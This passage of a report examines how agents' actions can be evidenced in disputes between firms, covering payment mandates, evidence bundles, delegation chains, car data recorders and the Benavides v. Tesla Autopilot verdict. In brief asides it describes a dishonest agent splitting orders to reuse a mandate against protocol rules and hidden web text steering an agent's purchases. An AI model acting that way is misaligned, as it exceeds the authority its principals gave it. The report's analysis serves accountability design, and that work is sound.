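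### Exposure of secrets

The drafts' main way to keep a firm's transcripts private is to register only a hash and leave the text with the firm. Bindschaedler and colleagues go further and encrypt each event under its own key. Firm A could give Firm B the key to the disputed order and keep the other 99 events in the batch private. But if a court compelled Firm A to hand over the key for the whole batch, all 100 would become readable.

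Hashes can also reveal short values. When an operator removes a sensitive field, Emirdag has the operator keep the plain SHA-256 hash of the original value. If Firm A removed the quantity, Firm B could hash every number from 1 to 1,000 and see which one matched. Mixing a secret random value into each hash would prevent this.

Even without the text, the time and number of each record reveal how active an agent is. A rival with access to the chain for Firm A's purchasing agent could see how often it buys. Emirdag advises custodians to protect this information as strictly as the records themselves, and leaves them to handle requests to erase personal data. Kühlewind and Birkholz similarly acknowledge that registration alone shows that something happened at a certain time.

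### Trust in the custodian

An outside custodian moves some of the trust from Firm A to another organisation, which may also be dishonest. Emirdag concedes that if the operator and the custodian collude, they can invent, suppress or change evidence without being detected by anyone who relies only on that custodian's receipts. If one organisation plays both roles, the guarantees do not hold.

For deployments that need more protection, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering records with several services and checking that they agree. This makes collusion harder but multiplies the cost. With a public blockchain, firms do not have to agree on a custodian in advance. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a blockchain useful mainly between strangers, and think that firms that have already agreed on an auditor may do better with an ordinary transparency service or a timestamping authority.

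Firms A, B and C already trade with one another, so they could name a service in their contracts. Firm A could also send Firm B the custodian's receipt with each order. Firm B would then hold a checkpoint. Firm A and the custodian could not rewrite the order afterwards without contradicting that checkpoint.

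## Payment mandates and evidence bundles shared between organisations

Firm B is safest if it already holds its own copy of the evidence when a dispute starts. Payment companies are designing such records for purchases by agents. Online shops have long assumed that a person presses "buy", which is not true when an agent makes the purchase, as PYMNTS reported in *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* when Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). More than 60 firms backed the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. In April 2026, Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance (2026) as a starting point for common standards. The Alliance is an industry body best known for its work on replacing passwords.

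### Who signs what in AP2

A mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may do for a customer. AP2's first version had separate mandates for the customer's intent, the shopping cart and the payment, and PayPal promised that these mandates would give merchants "dispute-grade evidence". AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate, which covers how it may pay.

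AP2 defines five roles, though one company can fill several. A shopping agent chooses the goods and places the order. A merchant sells them, and a payment processor handles the merchant's payments. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment. The "trusted surface" is the screen where the customer reads and approves the terms. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker because a language model handles its communication. It therefore bars language models from the trusted surface and requires predictable code to check every mandate.

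A customer who is present sees the finished order and approves it with a signature. A customer who wants the agent to buy later signs "open" mandates, which name the agent's key and set limits such as the allowed merchants and the maximum price. When the agent finds a suitable order, it uses that key to sign "closed" mandates for it.

| Record | Who signs it | When | Who checks or receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
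| Open mandates | The customer, or an agent provider that the checking firms trust | Before the agent shops | The firms that check the closed mandates |
| Checkout, with items and prices | The merchant | Once the agent has assembled an order | The shopping agent |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The customer if present, otherwise the agent | After the merchant signs the checkout | The merchant |
| Closed Payment Mandate | The customer if present, otherwise the agent | After the merchant signs the checkout | The credential provider, the payment processor and, where one is involved, the card network |
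| Checkout Receipt | The merchant | After it accepts or rejects the Checkout Mandate | The shopping agent |
| Payment Receipt | The payment processor | After it accepts or rejects the Payment Mandate | The shopping agent, the credential provider and sometimes the card network |

Hashes tie these records together. The closed Checkout Mandate contains the merchant's signed checkout and its hash. The Payment Mandate uses the same hash as its transaction ID, and each receipt contains the hash of its corresponding mandate. In the Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), part of a shopping standard that works with AP2, the buyer's signature also covers the merchant's. If either side later substituted a checkout with a different quantity, the records would no longer match.

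In a dispute, a reviewer repeats the merchant's checks on the Checkout Mandate, recalculates the hash of the checkout, and confirms that the payment and both receipts match. The reviewer can then use the mandates as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". AP2 does not specify who the reviewer is, which rules decide the outcome, or how long anyone must keep the records. A card network may hold the Payment Mandate, but it would have to get the Checkout Mandate from the agent or the merchant, and AP2 does not yet provide an automated way to request it.

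### Which mandate shows 50 or 500

Suppose Firm A's manager had authorised the disputed order through AP2 and then left the agent to buy. Firm B is the merchant, and Firm C's tool prepares the checkout for it, which AP2 allows because firms can delegate their roles. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines a limit on items and quantities. The manager's limit might look like this, with invented values:

```
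{ "type": "checkout.line_items",
  "items": [
    { "id": "line_1",
      "acceptable_items": [ { "id": "P-17", "title": "Part 17" } ],
      "quantity": 50 } ] }
```

Firm B has to reject any order whose items or quantities do not match. What the mandates reveal depends on where the error arose.

| What went wrong | Open mandate | Closed mandate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changed the quantity after the manager signed | 50 | 500 | Firm B must reject the order; if it ships, the records show that it missed the mismatch |
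| A wrong stock figure led the agent to propose 500 before the manager signed | 500 | 500 | The order passes, and Firm A has authorised 500 |
| In Firm C's catalogue, P-17 is a pack of ten | 50 | 50 | The order passes, and the firms disagree about what P-17 means |

The mandates settle the dispute in the first two rows, at least on authorisation. In the last row, they narrow it to one catalogue item. The check compares item IDs and quantities, so 50 packs satisfy a limit of 50. The outcome would then depend heavily on the checkout text that Firm B signed. If the text described the item as "Part 17, pack of 10", Firm A's agent accepted a clear description. If it listed only "Part 17", Firm A has the better argument.

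The Payment Mandate has no field for quantity, so it can catch an order for 500 units instead of 50 only through the price. At $4 a unit, 50 units cost $200 and 500 cost $2,000. A limit of $250 would stop the larger payment, even if the error came from confusing packs with single units, but a limit of $5,000 would let it through. The currency unit of the limit can also be misread. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50. Software that read this figure as dollars would allow 100 times as much as software that read it as cents.

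A dishonest or faulty agent might also reach 500 by sending the same open mandate with ten orders for 50. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the recipient rejected the previous attempt, but this rule relies on the agent, the participant AP2 trusts least, to comply. Ten different merchants would each see a valid order for 50, so the credential provider, which has to approve the payments, is better placed to notice the reuse.

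### What a valid mandate leaves unproved

A mandate records what the customer signed, which may differ from what the customer meant. If the manager had typed "restock P-17 for the month", the agent would have turned this into a number and drafted the mandate. AP2 does not cover that step, and the mandate has no required field for the original words. If the manager had then approved 500 after only skimming the screen, the approval would still have authorised 500. The typed instruction, if it survives, is in Firm A's own trace.

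The mandates also record little about why the agent chose an order. Hidden text on a web page or a wrong stock figure could lead it to pick the worst of several permitted suppliers, and every signature would still be valid. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), an individual draft on resolving disputes between agents, argues that earlier designs wrongly treat a valid cryptographic proof as evidence that someone has fulfilled a contract.

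Even the evidence of the customer's approval may come from someone else. AP2 lets firms trust an agent provider's signature instead of the customer's, and the signing key in its example of an open mandate is named `agent-provider-key-1`. If the manager denied having seen the terms, Firm B would depend on the provider's account of what the screen showed.

### The card networks' schemes

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which Google helped to develop, is meant to prove that a customer gave approval. According to the Legal Context Protocol, a site that describes such schemes, the card issuer signs a credential that links a customer to a means of payment, and the customer signs an authorisation with limits. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* gives the goal as a tamper-evident chain of evidence that the agent stayed within the authority a person gave it. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's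 chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the way to define consent and Verifiable Intent as the way to prove it. He wants the two to show what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds.

The limits in Verifiable Intent describe the transaction itself. An individual draft at the IETF proposes adding conditions outside the transaction, such as whether a trading venue is open or an account has enough money. A limit based on Firm A's actual stock level would be one such condition.

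American Express published a framework called Intent Intelligence on 13 October 2026. The customer approves the instructions and limits, and the system creates an ID and a token for them. The agent exchanges the token for a payment credential that covers only the approved purchase. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* reports that the framework differs from existing schemes mainly in that the card issuer learns of the customer's intent before the agent buys. In a company example reported in Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026), the system would block the purchase if a customer asked for white Nike shoes and the agent mistakenly ordered from Adidas.

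American Express also plans to protect cardholders from charges that result from an agent's error, if the agent is registered and sent the company the customer's authenticated intent. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked for* (2026) reports that customers must first try to return the goods where possible, and that protection may not cover subjective instructions such as "best" or "really nice". An instruction to buy 50 of part P-17 would probably qualify, but one to buy enough for the month might not, although such orders are the most likely to go wrong.

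### An evidence bundle for each message

Payment mandates cover purchases, but the agents of different firms also exchange requests, results and claims. In *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, Adil Alshammari and Hayretdin Bahsi propose packaging the evidence for each event into an "evidence bundle", and they built a prototype. Every bundle contains the sender's signature on the message and proof that the message's hash is in a signed log. The firms' agreed policy may also require the signature of an outside witness, proof that the log has only grown since an earlier checkpoint, a chain of delegated authority, or a receipt signed by the receiver.

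A program checks the bundle offline and either accepts or rejects it. Alshammari and Bahsi define acceptance separately from what the bundle proves. Let *P* be the policy, *C*(*P*) the checks it requires, *B* the bundle, *c* a claim, and *Req*(*c*) the checks that the claim needs:

- *B* is accepted under *P* if every check in *C*(*P*) succeeds.
- *B* supports *c* under *P* if *C*(*P*) includes every check in *Req*(*c*) and all of them succeed.

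If the policy does not require receipts, the program could accept Firm A's bundle for the order even though the bundle would not support the claim that Firm B received the order. The records the firms need to have kept therefore depend on the kind of dispute.

| Dispute | Evidence that bears on it | Question in the order for 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | The sender's signature, and proof that the log contains this exact message | Did Firm A's agent send the order? |
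| Receipt | A receipt signed by the receiver | Did Firm B admit the order for processing? |
| Delegation | The chain of authority, and any workflow evidence that the policy requires | Was the agent entitled to order for Firm A? |
| Prerequisites | The bundle for the earlier step, tied to this message | Had the manager approved this order first? |
| Log history | Proof that the log only grew, or a witnessed checkpoint | Did Firm A rewrite its log? |

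No row covers whether 500 was the right number. Alshammari and Bahsi say a bundle cannot prove that an agent's decision was correct.

Firms need to agree on the policy before a dispute and keep a copy, because a message accepted under a weaker policy may not have met the one in force at the time. The prototype does not detect when a weaker policy has been substituted. Its four optional checks are also off by default, so an arbitrator should ask which settings produced an "accept".

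### Genuine evidence in the wrong place

The prototype simulates a medical case with four messages. A family doctor's agent refers a patient, a consultant's agent orders a scan, a laboratory's agent returns the result, and a final agent submits a claim to an insurer. Alshammari and Bahsi generated 300 such cases, which gave 1,200 bundles. They then damaged valid bundles in 17 ways, for example by changing the message, removing the witness's signature or widening the scope of an agent's authority. With every check enabled, the program rejected all 17.

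The program did much worse with genuine evidence that the claim had not cited. Each insurance claim referred to one specific scan result. When the researchers replaced that result with another valid one from the same case and examination, the program accepted the claim in all 50 tests. A follow-up with earlier results produced 50 more wrong acceptances. The program had checked the result's type, case and examination, but not whether the claim cited that result.

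The researchers fixed the flaw by putting a reference to the exact earlier message inside the signed claim. The corrected program rejected all 200 wrong references. Firm A could exploit the same flaw by backing the order for 500 with a manager's genuine approval of a different order for the same part. A signed approval must therefore identify the order it covers, as AP2's closed mandates do with the hash of the checkout.

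Another experiment shows why a log entry cannot serve as a receipt. When the researchers added receipts signed by the receiver, the system correctly refused ten messages because an earlier step was missing or wrong. It had already written those messages to the log, so Firm A would be wrong to cite such an entry as proof that Firm B had accepted an order.

The storage and checking time seem modest for a dispute over one order. The median bundle took up 4.6 to 6.9 kilobytes, depending on the type of message. Checking an insurance claim and the result behind it took 0.93 seconds with every check on, and 0.35 seconds without the check against the shared history of checkpoints. Dropping any one of the other three optional checks made no measurable difference. The history check reads every stored record, so it takes longer as the history grows.

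These figures come from experiments on invented cases, run on a single computer without a language model. The log and the witness ran under the same administration, so nobody has tested the independence that would make a witness valuable. Stolen keys or collusion among the firms that produce the evidence would defeat the bundle, as they would the signed records proposed at the IETF.

### Proof of delegated authority

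AP2 does not yet cover an agent passing its mandate to another agent, as would have happened if Firm A's planning agent handed the purchase to its purchasing agent. For such cases, the bundles include a chain of signed permissions. Each permission identifies who granted it, who received it, what it allows, when it expires and which message it applies to. Each later permission also contains the hash of the one before it and may include only terms from that earlier permission.

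For the order, the manager would sign a permission for the planning agent, which would sign one for the purchasing agent. If the manager's permission specified a quantity of 50, a later permission in the chain for 500 would fail the check. The prototype's permissions cover the action, the medical case and the examination, so permissions for purchases would need a quantity field.

The chain has weak points. The program uses the time on the log's checkpoint to check whether a permission had expired, and whoever signs the log supplies that time. If Firm A runs the log, Firm B has to trust Firm A's clock. The prototype also doesn't check for revoked keys.

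Revocation raises a separate difficulty. Suppose Firm A cancelled the agent's authority ten minutes before the order, but the notice reached Firm B an hour later. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, argue that a checker needs to know whether the authority was valid when the agent acted, not only at the time of inspection. Knowing this does not settle who bears the loss, so the firms' policy has to state the effect of a late notice.

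### When one firm's records are not enough

Li and Xia, who work at an AI company of China Mobile, also propose a test for when firms need shared evidence at all. They apply it to one specific claim, such as "Firm A authorised this order for 500 units", and to one party that has to rely on that claim. Firms need shared rules for evidence if three conditions hold:

1. The claim depends on evidence or authority that more than one organisation controls.
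2. An outsider must check the claim or act on it, without letting the organisation that makes the claim also control all the evidence for it.
3. People must still be able to check the claim, or settle a disagreement about it, after a failure, a revocation or a conflict between records.

The claim about 500 units meets all three conditions. Firm A holds the approval, Firm C holds the conversion, and Firm B has to decide whether to ship and later whether to insist on payment. The claim "Firm A's spending check allowed the order under Firm A's own rules" does not meet all three, because Firm A alone controls the rule, the check and the log.

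Li and Xia consider some cases borderline, such as when an auditor must judge whether the part of a trace a company discloses fairly represents the whole run. METR faced this problem with OpenAI's transcripts. The answer depends on the audit's purpose and what assurance the auditor will accept.

The test's third condition is weak because the analyst chooses which failure or conflict to consider, and almost any claim between firms could be disputed. The first two conditions therefore probably determine most classifications. Li and Xia did not have independent analysts classify the same cases, so it is unknown how often two people would agree. A positive result also shows only that the firms need common rules, not that they need a central service.

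### From a valid signature to a legal result

If a claim meets the test, the firms still have to decide what a valid record would prove. Li and Xia separate six questions that people often merge when they call a record "verified".

| Property | General question | Question in the order for 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Did the stated issuer make this record? | Did Firm A's key sign the order? |
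| Integrity | Has it changed since then? | Is the quantity the one that Firm A signed? |
| Semantic conformance | Does it follow an agreed format and meaning? | Do both firms count in single units? |
| Policy acceptability | Does the party relying on it accept it under its own rules? | Does Firm B take orders of this size from agents? |
| Evidentiary sufficiency | Is there enough evidence for this decision, given the gaps and conflicts? | Can an arbitrator decide without Firm C's log? |
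| Legal effect | What follows under the law, the contract or a ruling? | Does Firm A have to pay for the extra 450 units? |

Signatures and hashes help with the first two properties. The disagreement over packs of ten concerns the third, so two firms could hold identical, correctly signed records and still disagree about the order. Even if they agreed on all of the first five, the contract and the law would still determine payment.

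Li and Xia use "evidence laundering" to mean passing off a false record under a valid signature. To counter it, they would require something beyond the producer's own signature, such as the other firm's record, a way to challenge the claim, or an assessment by someone who states what they examined.

The proposed record format begins with a fixed description of the task and the parties, to which each party adds its own signed statements without being able to overwrite anyone else's. If Firm A's agent reported that it had blocked an action and Firm B's system recorded the action's effect, both statements would remain, and a later challenge would cite each by its ID. A checker could compare times and the order of events but could not resolve a real contradiction, so the firms would need to have named someone in advance to do that.

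### No decided dispute so far

No court, arbitrator or card network appears to have published a decision that depended on a payment mandate or an evidence bundle. There have been few opportunities for one, since AP2 is at version 0.2 and Mastercard labels Verifiable Intent a draft, version 0.1. ABC Money reported in October that Intent Intelligence had no live integrations, and Infobae reported that American Express had seen no rise in disputes linked to agents' purchases. The evidence bundles are a laboratory prototype, and Li and Xia have built no software.

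Card companies are still working on a common method for sharing what a customer authorised an agent to do. Merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange this information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has drawn up a framework for sharing it. Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* reports that EMVCo asked for comments by 30 September.

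Until a scheme comes into wide use, older rules will decide most cases. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson says that credit card regulations currently provide the legal protection when an agent makes a fraudulent purchase online. Lawmakers and courts developed the law of delegation with human representatives, such as estate agents, in mind. Rinearson welcomed the industry's work on evidence but said that trust would need regulation in the long term. Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, speaking at the same conference as Rinearson, said that standards are normally much more mature when his organisation begins this kind of project.

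## Driving recorders and the Benavides v. Tesla trial

Car regulators required an AI system to keep records before payment companies began designing mandates for agents. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The driver must stay belted in the seat and be ready to take over. The system may switch on only if the car's recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), is working. OpenTelemetry's conventions have no such rule, so an agent can keep running while its tracing is broken.

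### What the recorder logs

The text of the regulation from UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, lists 16 kinds of event.

| Subject | Events |
|---|---|
| Who has control | Activation; deactivation, by the off switch or by the driver's steering, braking or accelerating |
| Handover | A request that the driver take over, with one of eight reasons, such as a system failure or an unbuckled driver |
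| Intervention by the car | Weakening or blocking of the driver's input; start and end of an emergency manoeuvre; a manoeuvre to reduce risk, such as stopping |
| Lane changes | Start, end and abandonment of a lane change; start and end of a deliberate lane crossing |
| Failure or crash | Severe failure of the system; severe failure of the vehicle; a detected collision; a signal that triggers the ordinary crash recorder |

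Each entry has the type of event, its reason where one applies, the date, and the time to the second, accurate to within one second. If several events share a time stamp, the record must show their order. An investigator must also be able to tell which software version the car was running at the time.

The regulation does not set a minimum number of entries. Manufacturers must document their recorder's capacity, and once the recorder is full, new entries replace the oldest. According to a footnote, UNECE's working party on automated vehicles was considering a figure of 2,500 time stamps, or about six months of use. Six months may be too short for a lawsuit. A wrecked car adds no new entries, but if the owner repairs the car and drives it again, new entries will eventually overwrite the record of the crash.

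Investigators can read the entries through the car's standard diagnostic port, using the manufacturer's instructions. The entries must survive an impact as severe as those in official crash tests, and the loss of the main power supply. The regulation leaves the question of who may read them to national and regional law. The international carmakers' association, OICA, pointed out this lack of common rules on access, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on vehicle regulation. OICA also noted that some countries wanted manufacturers to store more than the regulation requires, such as the car's location. The regulation requires only "adequate protection" against tampering, not the signatures or outside checkpoints in the IETF drafts.

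Suppose a car asks its driver to take over at 14:31:40, the driver takes the wheel at 14:31:48, and the car hits a lorry at 14:31:52. The recorder's entries would show that a person was driving for the last four seconds and had eight seconds' warning before that. They wouldn't show what the car's sensors had detected, or whether the car should have asked sooner. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party agreed that the recorder's main purposes were to monitor safety and to identify when the automated system was in control. It accepted that people could use the data to decide liability, but this was not the primary goal.

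### Crash recorders and newer rules

Ordinary cars have a different device, the event data recorder, which UN Regulation No. 160 covers. It continuously overwrites a short buffer of data, such as whether the anti-lock brakes are active and whether the airbag warning lamp is on, and saves the buffer in a crash. The regulation excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, the driver's identity, and the date and time. The recorder can therefore show how the car behaved just before impact, but not when or where the crash took place. EU law adds requirements on tampering, access through a standard interface, and anonymity.

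If a car has both devices, an investigator must be able to retrieve the crash data together with the DSSAD's entries from the 30 seconds before the crash recorder's trigger. National law may require the car to give only the interval before the trigger, without the date and time. In that case, the interval links the two records without a shared clock.

In a fully automated vehicle, the automated system is usually the only possible driver, which is probably one reason newer rules require more data. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UNECE forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. Manufacturers must monitor how their vehicles perform on real roads, and each vehicle needs a recorder for safety-relevant data. The UN version is numbered 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments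 introduced in the draft*.

According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the vehicle logs time-stamped events, such as leaving the conditions in which the system can operate, and a continuous series of measurements around a trigger such as a collision. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposed change to the draft in which the experts on recorders later agreed to make camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs also records that the guidance went into an annex of the new regulation and that Sweden's representative asked whether Regulation No. 157 would follow.

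| | Crash recorder | DSSAD under No. 157 | DSSAD for fully automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it saves data | At a crash | At each listed event | At each listed event, and continuously around a trigger |
| What it saves | Measurements of the car's behaviour | Type of event and reason | Events, vehicle movement, sensor data and images |
| Date and time | No | Yes | Yes |
| What it can show | How the car moved | Whether the person or the system was driving | Also something of what the system could detect |

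The change resembles turning on content capture in an agent's trace. The earlier DSSAD records the names and times of events, much like a default OpenTelemetry trace, while the newer one also records some of the information the system had available to act on.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

No rule required a DSSAD in the car in *Benavides v. Tesla*, George McGee's 2019 Model S. It had Autopilot, a "Level 2" system, which assists a driver who remains responsible. On 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida, McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured. Benavides's estate sued Tesla in a Florida state court in 2021. Tesla moved the case to the federal court in Miami, which later combined it with a suit that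 Angulo had filed in the same federal district. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025) notes that Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to rely on Autopilot.

The fullest public account of the car's data is the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida wrote it in June 2025 to decide which claims and experts a jury should hear.

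| When | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|
| McGee's three months with the car | 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, after which he often shifted into Park and back into Drive to use Autopilot again |
| Earlier on the last trip | One strikeout and five audible warnings |
| 66 seconds before the crash | A visual alert that the cruise control would not brake |
| Approaching the junction | The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible warning and did not brake |
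| 1.65 seconds before the crash | Autopilot aborted and displayed an alert, without giving a cause |

Even this agreed record is inconsistent. According to one footnote in the order, McGee received no other alerts between the warning about braking and the crash, but another footnote places the abort, with its visual alert, in that interval. A recorder built to Regulation No. 157 would have been too coarse to help much, since it would show a gap of 1.65 seconds as one or two seconds.

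A log that recorded only when Autopilot was activated and deactivated would also have done little to settle who was driving. The cruise control limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator to go faster, so he controlled the speed while Autopilot kept steering. Both sides agreed that he never pressed the pedal more than 20% of the way and that Autopilot stays engaged at that level. They disagreed about whether pressing it had turned off the car's control of its speed and its automatic emergency braking.

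The evidence of control was much clearer in a Texas crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

### Two readings of the same data

Before the trial, Tesla said that a distracted driver had caused the crash and that it had "nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" (Fortune, 2025). Strong evidence supported this. McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and had not been looking. He agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away and that detecting the stop sign was his job, not the car's. The plaintiffs accepted that an attentive driver could have avoided the collision or made it less severe.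 Their expert Alan Moore had never conclusively said that the emergency brakes should have engaged.

The plaintiffs argued that, in the months before the crash, Autopilot had encouraged McGee to trust it too much. Tesla's manual limited Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, to highways and limited-access roads, but its software let drivers use Autopilot on rural roads like this one. The plaintiffs said the company had recorded McGee's misuse in 23 strikeouts without training him or significantly restricting his use. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance, addresses this danger. Its text on EUR-Lex leaves responsibility with the driver but notes that drivers are likely to supervise a better system less closely.

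No log could show whether McGee would have reached for the phone without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, another of the plaintiffs' experts, conceded in her deposition that any answer would be "speculative". An investigator who controls the model can replay an agent's run with one thing changed, which was not possible with McGee's drive.

Judge Bloom let the main claims, defective design and failure to warn, go to trial. She dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, as the defence law firm WSHB explains.

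### The data that Tesla said it did not have

The parties also disputed access to the crash data. After the verdict, *The Washington Post* reported that Tesla had told the plaintiffs it did not have key data from the crash. A hacker working for the plaintiffs had then recovered the data from a chip in the car. Tesla later acknowledged in court that a copy had been on its servers, but it denied deliberately hiding it.

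The chip gave the plaintiffs a second source, which is unusual for evidence of this kind. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant records from the other, and a court can penalise a party that fails to preserve electronic records. But a plaintiff can challenge a claim that a record can't be found only if they know or suspect that it exists. When a car sends data to its maker, the maker normally knows what was sent and the injured person doesn't. A company's honest failure to search properly has the same effect on that person as concealment. The European Union is approaching the problem by requiring parties to disclose evidence and applying presumptions against those that don't.

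In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argues that the jury should not have heard some of this, listing the admission of "data-related evidence" as a prejudicial error that calls for a new trial. The objection deserves weight, because jurors who disapprove of how a company handled evidence might blame it more for the crash. But if courts always kept such evidence from juries, companies would have less reason to search their servers carefully.

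### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury held Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. *Benavides v. Tesla*, a report on the site CarComplaints, gives the award against Tesla as $242,570,000. Of this, $200 million was punitive damages, meant to punish and deter. The remaining $42.57 million compensated the plaintiffs for 33% of their total losses of $129 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately, and Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial.

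The jury divided fault by percentage, so it could find McGee mostly at fault and still hold Tesla responsible for a third. The labels in Who&When and TraceElephant instead name one responsible agent and one decisive step. A verdict doesn't include reasons for its percentages, so it is unclear how much the strikeouts, the car's detection of the Tahoe or the recovered data influenced the jurors.

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee was the sole cause, that the car was not defective and that the verdict lacked reliable expert evidence. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In September, the plaintiffs told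 that court that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety and that the car's defects led to the crash, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). On 9 November, Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reported that Tesla was urging the court to throw the verdict out and blamed the driver's recklessness.

### How machine records reach a US jury

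A machine's log can be challenged in a US federal court on two main grounds. The first is hearsay, the rule against using a statement made outside court to prove that what it says is true. The rule has an exception for business records that an organisation made as a regular practice, at or near the time of the events they describe, if nothing suggests that they are untrustworthy. If Firm A's staff wrote a summary of the order for 500 units after the dispute began, it would probably not qualify for this exception, whereas the routine trace does. Courts often hold that the hearsay rule does not apply to data that a machine generates by itself, because no person made a statement.

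The second requirement is authentication, which means showing that the record is what its owner says it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can describe the system that made the record and show that it produces accurate results. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person do this in a written certificate instead of in court. Rule 902(14) allows the same for data copied from a device, usually by comparing the hash of the copy with that of the original. An engineer at Firm A could certify the firm's trace, and Firm B could challenge the certificate.

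Authentication is a low bar, so a court may admit a log that contains errors and let the jury decide how much to trust it. Some lawyers think Rule 901(b)(9) confuses authentication with reliability. In October 2025, an adviser discussed this criticism in a memo for the committee that drafts the evidence rules. The adviser warned that repealing the rule could make simpler machine records harder to authenticate, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review.

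The committee's proposed Rule 707 deals with machine output that resembles an expert's opinion. Bexis (2025), a pseudonymous author on a drug and device law blog, reprints the draft. A court could admit such output without an expert witness only if it met Rule 702's standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied.

Firm A's trace would mostly fall outside such a rule, because an entry recording an order for 500 is not an opinion. The rule would probably apply if Firm A gave the trace to a language model and offered as evidence the model's answer that Firm C caused the error. Zhu and Pu's tests, in which some models gave a single origin even when the evidence fitted two, would then be relevant to whether the method was reliable.

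The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reports that it held two hearings on proposed Rule 707 and received more than 70 written comments. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, called the proposal too broad, according to the law firm Proskauer. The American Bar Association opposed it as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule and planned a small conference on it for the autumn. In June, the body above it sent the proposal back for revision and further study, along with a separate question about deepfakes. No version could take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), and until then judges have to apply the existing rules to AI output.

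### From cars to software agents

Software agents could borrow features of the driving recorder. Firm A's purchasing agent could be built not to start unless its log was working. An industry could also agree on a short list of events, each with a fixed meaning, that every such agent must record: start and stop, a manager's approval, a block by a spending check, a handover to a person, and an order. These records would show whether a manager had approved the order for 500 units and whether the agent or a person had placed it. They would not show where the figure of 500 came from, just as the DSSAD's entries don't show what the car's sensors detected.

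The list of events to record is harder to write for an agent than for a car. UNECE could settle on 16 kinds of event because a lane keeping system does few things, all on one type of road. A purchasing agent can use any tool connected to it, and the event that matters in a dispute may be one that nobody thought to include. Regulators can also check a car model before it is sold, because the manufacturer needs their approval, whereas Firm A can give its agent a new tool at any time without approval.

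A car usually has one manufacturer that is responsible for the finished product, including its recorder. The order, however, passed through three firms, and even a perfect recorder at Firm A would not capture a conversion into packs of ten at Firm C. Regulators would have to require compatible records from all three.

The plaintiffs in *Benavides* also had access to a copy of the data on hardware outside Tesla's control, so they could contradict Tesla's account of it. The records of an agent's run are usually stored on the servers of its operator or a cloud provider. If Firm A said that it had kept no trace of the order, Firm B would have no chip to examine, and would need a copy or a receipt that someone else had stored at the time.

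## The European Union's rules on AI logs and on evidence in liability claims

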